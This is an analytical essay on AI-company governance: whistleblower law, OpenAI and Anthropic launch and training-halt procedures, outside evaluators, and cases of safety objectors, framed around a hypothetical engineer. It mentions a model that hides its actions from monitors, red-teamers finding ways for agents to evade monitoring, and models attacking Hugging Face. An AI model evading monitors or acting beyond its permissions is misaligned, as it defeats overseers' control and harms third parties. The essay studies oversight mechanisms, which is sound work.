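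| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current and former employees, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Compensation, protection from retaliation, and a reply to the report |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger from AI | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

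Ines would struggle to meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic danger, but the law's other ground for reporting may suit her better. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an employee who sees the company break its own framework can report that without predicting any deaths. She has to choose the recipient carefully, because Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers, but not journalists.

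A court can make a company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a retaliation case, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employers must also tell staff about their rights in writing every year and get them to acknowledge the notice. That could help employees who don't know about internal channels, a problem AIWI found in its interviews. But many of the people who receive the notice won't qualify for the protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible, and Transformer notes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly. AIWI observes that OpenAI doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous channel, which goes further than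 the law seems to require.

California's legislators did not intend to give employees a say over launches. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned, treats whistleblower protection as a way to increase transparency, alongside outside evaluations and published information. The law itself, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), also states an intent to create more transparency, and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. On this theory, employees supply information, the public and regulators react to it, and the developer still makes the decisions.

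European law covers far more people. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy extends its protections to job applicants, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders and volunteers, among others, where the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires it. The directive gives a company seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to say what it has done. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when nobody acted on an earlier report in time or the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

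The AI Act applies this directive to violations of the Act. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, says this explicit protection was due to start in August 2026. The EU had opened a secure tool for reporting violations in November 2025. In the EU, unlike in California, a report can reach a body with the power to stop a release, because the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model. But the Commission would first have to investigate and agree, which it could hardly do within days, and an engineer in San Francisco may struggle to show that the directive covers her.

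The federal bill would do the most for employees elsewhere in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with some support from both parties. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues were urging legislators to strengthen the proposals before them. Whom the bill protects would depend largely on how the final version defines danger. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst quoted by Transformer, doubts that rules written around public health would clearly cover a risk such as highly persuasive AI systems. Such rules might also not clearly cover a model that hides from its monitors.

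Until Congress acts, federal law can fail to protect an employee who reports a concern only to her manager. AIWI points to a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't protect whistleblowers who report internally and never go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. It also cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. This is partly because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. Still, every AI company asks employees to raise concerns internally first, and an employee who does so may be giving up legal protection.

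The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, though Transformer notes that Anthropic openly supported SB 53. None of the three measures in the table lets an employee hold up a release, and companies would presumably fight much harder against a law that did. A court applying SB 53 could order Ines's company to give her job back, but by then the model she objected to would have been on sale for months.

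### The case for argument without a veto

Defenders of this arrangement can say that most good decisions never need a veto. For example, an engineer might mention a problem while the team is still designing the tests, and a manager changes the plan without anyone outside the room hearing about it. OpenAI similarly tells staff that ordinary discussion is often the best place for safety concerns, because judging them takes a lot of context. That is fair, since the people who work on a model understand it better than a compliance officer does. Jensen and Meckling's argument about hard-to-convey knowledge applies to a hotline report as much as to Ines's memo.

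A company can also invite everyone to argue, including contractors and new recruits, because a mistaken Slack post wastes only an hour of people's time. A mistaken stop can waste weeks, so a company that gave everyone the right to stop work might never release anything. Transformer reports that executives fear stronger protections would make their companies unmanageable. Early warning also matters, because only employees are in a position to notice a danger before a launch.

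Avasare sorts controversial growth experiments into those he dislikes but will allow if someone believes in them strongly enough, and those the company shouldn't run whatever the results. Anything that compromises AI safety belongs in the second group. An employee could therefore stop an experiment by convincing Avasare it was unsafe, without any formal right to stop it and probably without anyone outside the team knowing. But Avasare does the sorting, so the experiment would go ahead if the employee failed to convince him.

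Outsiders cannot tell whether an internal channel has quietly succeeded or quietly failed. Transformer argues that these channels can act as a pressure valve, catching problems early, making staff more satisfied and reducing the risk that people take documents outside the company. As with the hotlines that Stubben and Welch studied, a company could gain the last two benefits without changing any of its launches.

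Better records would help to tell the successes from the failures. Anthropic has committed to monitoring how its reporting policy works, with internal and external reviews, and AIWI says it has informally shared some information about use of the channel with METR, an outside evaluator. But counting reports to the official channel would miss the arguments on Slack, which the defence relies on. Slack keeps dated messages, so a reviewer with access could pick twenty past launches, find the objections employees had posted beforehand, and check whether the plan changed after each one. The reviewer would also have to ask the decision-makers why they changed the plan, since a launch can slip for many reasons unrelated to an engineer's request for a delay.

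## Who can stop a training run or a launch at AI companies

Employees who report a concern to a hotline, argue on Slack or complain to a regulator still leave the decision about a model to somebody else. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison from early 2025, companies' safety frameworks set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are too weak for the risk. Somebody has to determine that a condition has been met, and somebody needs the authority to order the halt. OpenAI has published enough of its rules to show who those people are at each stage from training to release.

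### Who decides on a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety framework. When the company published a second one in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the first as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. A launch that falls under the framework goes through four steps:

1. Staff report on what the model can do, how the company would prevent severe harm, and how much risk would remain.
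2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports. It can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend changes.
3. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and accepts whatever risk remains.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

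The advisory group has little independence from the person it advises. Leadership appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends. OpenAI wants the recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group can't delay a launch by failing to agree, because leadership may decide without it. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster". This committee of senior people therefore has less power over a launch than Ines would have on the fifth rung of her ladder, where she could hold a release for ten working days.

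Under these rules, Ines could ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, though the company could withhold highly sensitive parts. The officials who launched Challenger never heard about the engineers' objection, and a summary would help Ines find out whether hers had reached the decision-makers. But if the chief executive had read her logs and accepted the risk, the company would have followed the framework, and she would have no violation to report.

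The board could still stop the launch. The framework gives its committee "visibility into processes" and the power to review decisions, but doesn't require the board to approve a launch. The directors would have to learn about the problem, meet and agree within a week, or else recall a model that people were already using.

### Limits that OpenAI set in advance

The framework also sets limits that apply whether or not anyone objects. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards. For cybersecurity, that level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

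This is the sort of threshold the Deepwater Horizon's crew lacked, and it has had some effect. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some development on safety grounds for the first time that August, after concluding that its unreleased model Astra presented a Critical risk. But the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume.

These limits are a poor fit for Ines's discovery. OpenAI puts a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards, including by deceiving people, in a research category, so the company studies it but has not set High and Critical levels for it. If Ines's model also reached the High level in at least one of the three tracked categories, such as cyberattacks, OpenAI would plan to require safeguards that work despite the hiding. Otherwise, her logs would not trigger any such requirement.

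OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, suits her case better. OpenAI wrote it to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI models. It covers the risk of losing control of a model, including some internal uses where the model might get around human oversight. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced that risk.

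Even so, Ines would have trouble using it. The second of its three levels for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection", and her model hides things only occasionally. OpenAI also calls most of these levels exploratory. The document refers readers back to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on deployment, and that framework gives the decision to the chief executive. OpenAI would violate SB 53 if it released a model it had judged too dangerous, but if it wrongly judged the same model acceptable, it could release it and still be following the framework.

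OpenAI can also change the limits. The advisory group reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, but leadership decides, so the person the rules restrain can amend them. Changes to the newer document get more scrutiny. OpenAI presents important ones to the board's safety committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for EU purposes. It also publishes its reasons for these changes within 30 days of making them.

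OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall danger, publicly admit what it is doing, and remain more careful than the other company. These are real restrictions, but a rival's release could still weaken Ines's case against a launch only days later.

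### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

In August 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff something much closer to a stop right. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting one of these signs. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

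Unlike Columbia's engineers, the people on call don't have to prove that anything is wrong. The rule also resembles Toyota's andon cord, since a team that is still arguing when the time runs out is supposed to stop. A false alarm should do little harm to any one person, because the software raised it and three teams share the response. F should therefore be small in the formula for when people use a stop right, so they should be willing to pause on fairly weak evidence.

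Toyota's line stops by itself, while someone at OpenAI still has to act. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This wouldn't stop a manager from acknowledging the alert, thinking it is probably nothing and letting the run continue, so the August rule would still depend on the team's willingness to pause.

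OpenAI has also made its systems for stopping models faster. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's safeguards in November, OpenAI can halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. At that speed, most of any delay will come from people deciding whether to give the order.

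OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. By Frey and Gallus's reasoning, using that much computing power makes the August rule a more credible signal than a plaque would be. But the 30 minutes start when the software raises an alert, and Ines complains that her model hides what it does from the software. An engineer who finds a fault that the monitor misses needs another way to start the 30 minutes. The May framework lists "employee escalation" among the ways OpenAI might learn of a safety incident, and the company's response teams can act to contain one, so a report from Ines could lead to a pause. She would first have to persuade the people who sort the reports that hers described an incident.

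### Three vetoes over training

The September guidelines also cover scaling decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the company should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

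According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague should write a dissent report on the safety case, looking for weaknesses and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The safety committee and auditors can see the documents. If somebody later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

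This would give Ines several ways to influence the decision. She could write the dissent report, and because she would believe what she wrote, she should be more persuasive than the appointed devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiments. She would have no veto, but three people who do would read her report before deciding. If she made her discovery during training, her logs might also count as a problem that could invalidate the safety case. But these guidelines are about training, and her model is a week from release, so they would have been most useful to her in the spring, when the first odd logs appeared.

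The table shows who can stop a training run or a launch, according to OpenAI's documents. The last two rows come from guidelines described as still being put into practice.

| What somebody wants to stop | Who advises or raises the alarm | Who can stop it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision | No release until the chief executive or designee decides |
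| Development of a model at the Critical level | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse the decision | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Activity that sets off a top-priority alert | Monitoring software | Safety, security and research teams on call | Nothing stops unless the teams pause it |
| A frontier reinforcement learning run | Author of the dissent report | Any of the senior reviewers | No run without a safety case |
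| A run with an unacknowledged alert | Monitoring software | Automatic | The run pauses |

Several reviewers who can each veto a run catch more dangerous runs than one reviewer. Suppose each of three reviewers would veto half of the dangerous runs and a tenth of the safe ones. If they judged independently, together they would stop 87.5% of the dangerous runs and 27% of the safe ones. But if all three rely on the same tests and the same colleagues' opinions, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the second and third vetoes may add very little.

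Their positions in the company could also make them less independent. 凤凰网 reports that research leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but they may also have launch dates to meet. A research leader who reviews a run from their own department is also partly approving their own work. The head of safety should be a check on this, but Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice president as Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left. A head of safety whose boss also runs research would find it harder to refuse a run than would the separately funded authority that the Columbia board wanted.

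Outsiders can't always tell who does the safety work. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI insisted that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The same specialists still send reports to the advisory group if OpenAI is right, but they have moved if the newspaper is right, even though the chain of decisions looks the same on paper.

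It is also unclear how the vetoes fit with the *Preparedness Framework*, which gives the chief executive all final decisions. If the head of safety vetoed a run that the chief executive wanted, each could cite a different document in support. OpenAI says that it is working on a framework to codify the new practices, which could settle the matter. Until it does, Baker and colleagues would regard the vetoes as influence that the company can take back.

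### Anthropic and the pledge it dropped

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were good enough to go ahead. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. Anthropic created the trust, whose members own no stock in the company, to choose a growing proportion of its directors. The trust could in time replace directors who ignored a danger, but the policy didn't give it a vote on individual launches.

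Requiring two people to agree is safer than relying on one, if the second is willing to refuse. Jared Kaplan, who was the officer in December 2025, is also Anthropic's chief science officer. He understands the models and has the standing to contradict the chief executive, but he also has a great deal invested in the company's research, so he is not independent in the sense the Columbia board meant.

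The policy's most important check was a company commitment, rather than any one person's authority, to pause development if Anthropic's models became capable enough and its safeguards weren't ready. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company "dialed back that language" in February 2026. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful developers continued might make the world less safe, because those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

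That argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company that stops for a year may well lose its best staff and its influence over everyone else. But OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August without waiting for its competitors, which suggests that even a company in a race can manage a short pause. Anthropic's reasoning is also a problem if every company adopts it, because each can then cite the others as its reason to continue.

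Critics took up the change again in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed it within a week. The organisers cited the February decision and complained that Anthropic was racing to build the self-improving AI it warned about. Anthropic's response to OpenAI's pause partly answers them. It said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that is true, the old promise would not have applied that month.

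The promise mattered to somebody like Ines because it made leaders justify going ahead. If they wanted to train past the limit without adequate safeguards, they had to change a published policy and defend the change. Once the promise was gone, an engineer who wanted a pause had to win the argument on its merits, against people who could reply that a rival would not wait.

### Evaluators inside the building

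Both companies have since brought in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI described its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations work within agreed limits and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

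Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access may be similar, but a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to stop an activity, while METR's staff cannot order a company to stop a training run or a launch. If Ines showed them her logs on Monday, they could repeat her tests and might tell senior people by Wednesday that she was right. They could also say so publicly, probably some time after the release.

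Publication can still change what a company does. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October, describes how two researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the software that monitored OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that reinforcement learning runs had no such monitoring when their work began. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models. This change can't be credited to the research alone, because the Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a strong reason to make it during the same weeks.

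Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues worried that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. They say they followed the rules on outside contacts then in place, during an investigation for which OpenAI was still writing its policies, and they ask the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four evaluators it announced in November. But engineers who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably tell a resident evaluator less.

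Some people want to go further and let outside auditors stop a company. In one popular version, a developer must convince auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and has to halt development until it has answered their concerns. Westover (2026) makes two main objections to this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The first is that checking at deployment is too late, because a company can do harm earlier, for instance by letting somebody steal its discoveries. The second is that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would be relying on loose judgement under heavy pressure to approve, and might approve the same dangerous models that the public would have got without them.

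The first objection is weaker against OpenAI's September guidelines, which apply to training runs. The second applies fully, and OpenAI partly concedes it by calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft. But if nobody can make a safety case, a reviewer could also conclude that the run should wait. Whether a veto protects anyone then depends on what its holder does when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was when Thiokol's managers approved the launch in 1986.

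### Bills that would let the government block a model

American officials may eventually get the power to block dangerous models, which neither evaluators nor employees have. By August 2026, some members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, compares three larger proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones. Congress had passed none of the three by then.

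- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to make the case against each model it wanted to block.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

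It would matter a good deal to Ines whether the regulator can only block a release or has to approve it first. If it can only block, it has to notice her model, understand the problem and act before Thursday. If the company needs approval, the model stays unreleased while officials read her logs, and an official who doesn't understand the hiding behaviour can wait for a better explanation. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole recommend the same thing to a superior who can't tell which project would do the damage.

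Requiring approval also has drawbacks. Officials know much less about a model than the people who built it, and they may hold up a useful release for months because nobody gets blamed for waiting. An approval that applies only to releases also would not have covered the Hugging Face incident. The SAFE AI draft does better on both points, at least in principle, because its evaluators would work inside the company and its limits could apply to training. Employees who object would also have a colleague who reports to someone with the power to say no.

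### A person, a date, a number and a stop that works

OpenAI's launch decision does poorly on Rosenbacke and colleagues' test, which requires a named owner, a start date, a measurable number and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The owner is the chief executive "or a person designated by them", so the public can't be sure who accepted the risk of any particular model. The framework has a date, April 2025. It quantifies the scale of disaster it is meant to prevent, but not how likely a disaster must be before the company has to refuse a launch. OpenAI has restricted a model at least once. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for very long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. That shows the company can withdraw a model from its own staff, which is easier than withdrawing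 one from paying customers.

The 30-minute rule is better documented, since OpenAI has published its date, the teams responsible and a time limit that an evaluator with access to the logs could check. A record of how often the teams ran out of time and whether they then paused would complete the documentation. The vetoes over training have three job titles and a publication date, but 卜 describes them as still going into practice, which leaves open when they took effect. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI announced another training pause on the day it published the vetoes, but a pause alone doesn't show whether a reviewer, an alert or the chief executive caused it.

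Anthropic does well on the first item because it has named its Responsible Scaling Officer. But in February it dropped the pledge that had been its clearest public statement of when that officer would have to stop a training run or a launch.

Both companies could easily test their procedures for halting a training run or launch. In 2025, however, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts test the software, but drills can also test how people respond. With METR's staff already on site, a company could have an engineer raise an invented but realistic objection three days before a launch, without warning the managers. The evaluators could then record who answered, how long it took and whether the launch stayed on schedule.

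## AI company cases in which objectors lost influence

Published cases probably make objecting look more hopeless than it is. Journalists write about it when an AI company fires a safety researcher or one resigns in public, but they rarely hear about an engineer who explains a fault to her director and gets a launch delayed by two weeks.

Published cases can make objections seem to fail more often than they do. Suppose employees raise 100 serious objections in a year and managers change the plan after 60 of them. If journalists learn of and publish one of those 60 cases and ten of the other 40, a reader who counted the published cases would put the failure rate at 91% instead of 40%. These figures are invented because nobody has the real ones. Estimates of how common retaliation is vary widely even among surveys, which also reach people who never made the news.

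Some cases also get far more attention than others. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views in five days for the post in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. View counts don't measure how much influence each of them had lost.

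People who leave may also be unable to describe what happened. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage. Some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have given so little detail because of the agreements, or because they had little more to tell.

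Companies often dispute why an employee left, and both sides can be partly right. She may have broken a rule that her managers would have overlooked in somebody less troublesome. The best check would be to compare her treatment with that of people who broke the same rule without having raised objections, but outsiders almost never learn this. A case can still show what power an objector held, what happened when she used it, and whether recognition came before or after she lost influence, though not whether one caused the other.

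### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. They warned that companies were training these models on more text than anyone could check, that the models repeated the prejudices in that text, and that the training used a lot of energy. Google was already using such a model in its search engine.

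The two women could choose what their team studied, but they had no final say over what Google published or which models it built. That autumn, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had criticised it and why, and wrote that unless she got satisfactory answers, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues that there was no point in writing more documents about diversity, because nothing changed afterwards. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

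Google's managers said the paper had ignored relevant research and that Gebru had not allowed reviewers enough time. They also called her email inconsistent with what they expected of a manager. More than two thousand Google employees signed a protest, and the chief executive apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. Mitchell reportedly used a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company.

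Google had recognised Gebru and Mitchell well before they lost their jobs. It hired Gebru after she helped show that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and it gave her a team to lead with Mitchell. This respected position didn't make her easier to manage, but her reputation probably brought more people to her defence. Google changed its research reviews after the protest but didn't take her back. In 2022 *Time* magazine named her one of the hundred most influential people in the world, but this gave her no say over Google's models, just as Boisjoly's award gave him none over boosters.

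### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had a much stronger decision right than any researcher, because a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. On 17 November four of the six dismissed Sam Altman. Their only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, said the following year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The objection was therefore mainly about whether the board could supervise the company, and safety was one part of that.

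Altman returned five days later. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered to hire them. Platformer points out that employees held equity potentially worth millions of dollars if the company kept growing commercially. Most of the old directors left, and more business-minded ones replaced them.

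In this case the staff used the threat to leave against the objectors, whereas Hirschman treated it as a source of strength for people who object. Microsoft's offer meant the staff had little to lose by leaving, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without them. In Gehlbach's model, leaders have to give way under those conditions.

An outside law firm investigating for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion. It attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust between him and the board, not to concern about product safety or the pace of development. That differs from Toner's emphasis, though a board could easily lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told it about safety.

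Recognition had no apparent connection with this outcome. OpenAI's directors had the formal authority to make their decision but not enough power to enforce it, because the people affected refused to accept it. The directors had also given employees only one vague sentence about candour to judge the decision by, whereas NASA's administrator explained his reasons when he overruled two senior colleagues in 2006.

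Ines's right to hold a release for ten days might last longer than the board's decision did, because her colleagues would have to accept a short delay rather than the loss of a popular leader. But if the release would determine the value of their shares, some of them might threaten to leave over the delay too.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. Such public recognition and so large a resource were unusual for a research group.

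Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time about the company's priorities, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that month that it had never received close to a fifth, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

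OpenAI's promise of computing power could be read in different ways. Suppose the company had 100 units a year in 2023 and the total doubled every year. The team might have had 20 units in each of the four years, or only 5 a year for four years.

| Year | OpenAI's total | Team's share if it gets 20 units every year | Team's share if 20 units are spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
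| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

OpenAI could also have planned to deliver most of the promised computing power in the final year of the commitment. Leike could then have been short of machines in the first ten months without the company having broken its word. Either way, he had no decision right over the computing power, so he still had to ask for it. If he had controlled a reserved allocation, product teams would have needed his permission to use it.

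After Leike left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply. Altman publicly thanked Leike for his contribution to the company's safety culture, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and promised to do it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month.

The public thanks came too late to have reduced Leike's influence. The announcement of the team is a better candidate for recognition that replaced power. It gave OpenAI credit for taking the danger seriously, and outsiders couldn't check whether the team got the promised computing power. But it didn't keep Leike from asking for more or from leaving. OpenAI's leaders may instead have meant the promise when they made it, then wanted the computing power for something else once ChatGPT had become so popular. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing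 how managers answered the team's requests and whether they cited the promise as a reason to wait.

### The preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. The team could provide evidence against a launch but could not stop it. No member is publicly known to have objected to a particular decision that summer, so this case involves people whose ordinary job was to find reasons for concern.

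According to Constantin, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. Separate senior people in existing teams took over responsibility for biological risks and cyber risks, and OpenAI called this streamlining before its stock market listing. Nobody seems to have lost a job. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. It said that strong research leaders covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

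Neither side disputes that different people now own different risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which is a narrower dispute than the headline suggests. In practice, Ines would need to know where to send her logs. A model that hides its actions from a monitor doesn't clearly fall to the biology lead or the cyber lead, and each could reasonably assume the other was dealing with it. Jain might prevent that, much as the safety lead did in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, if she has the time and authority to look at risks that fall between the specialists.

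Two years earlier, Platformer had described a pattern at technology companies. Executives hire idealistic people to build safeguards, lose interest, cut the team's funding, reorganise it out of existence, and then announce that its work is everyone's responsibility. OpenAI's answer only partly fits this pattern, because the company named one person to oversee the work. There is also no sign that the team received recognition before or after the change, so the case does not support the idea that recognition made up for a loss of influence.

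### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers were under, though he did not argue that it was fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own to develop such systems. In one post he suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

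The Anthropic whistleblower had been at the company for only four months and had no known power over training runs. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. Because he gave up the Anthropic shares, his warning is harder to dismiss as an attempt to raise the company's value.

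Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Nobody has reported that his managers refused a request from him to stop something. His case is therefore an example of someone giving up whatever influence he had by leaving, and is little evidence of how Anthropic treats an objector who stays and keeps asking.

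Two people who stayed backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

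They mostly confirmed the danger and the lack of a solution, and neither endorsed everything Coxon had written. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic is doing its best is hard to reconcile with Coxon's claim that the company is not acting responsibly.

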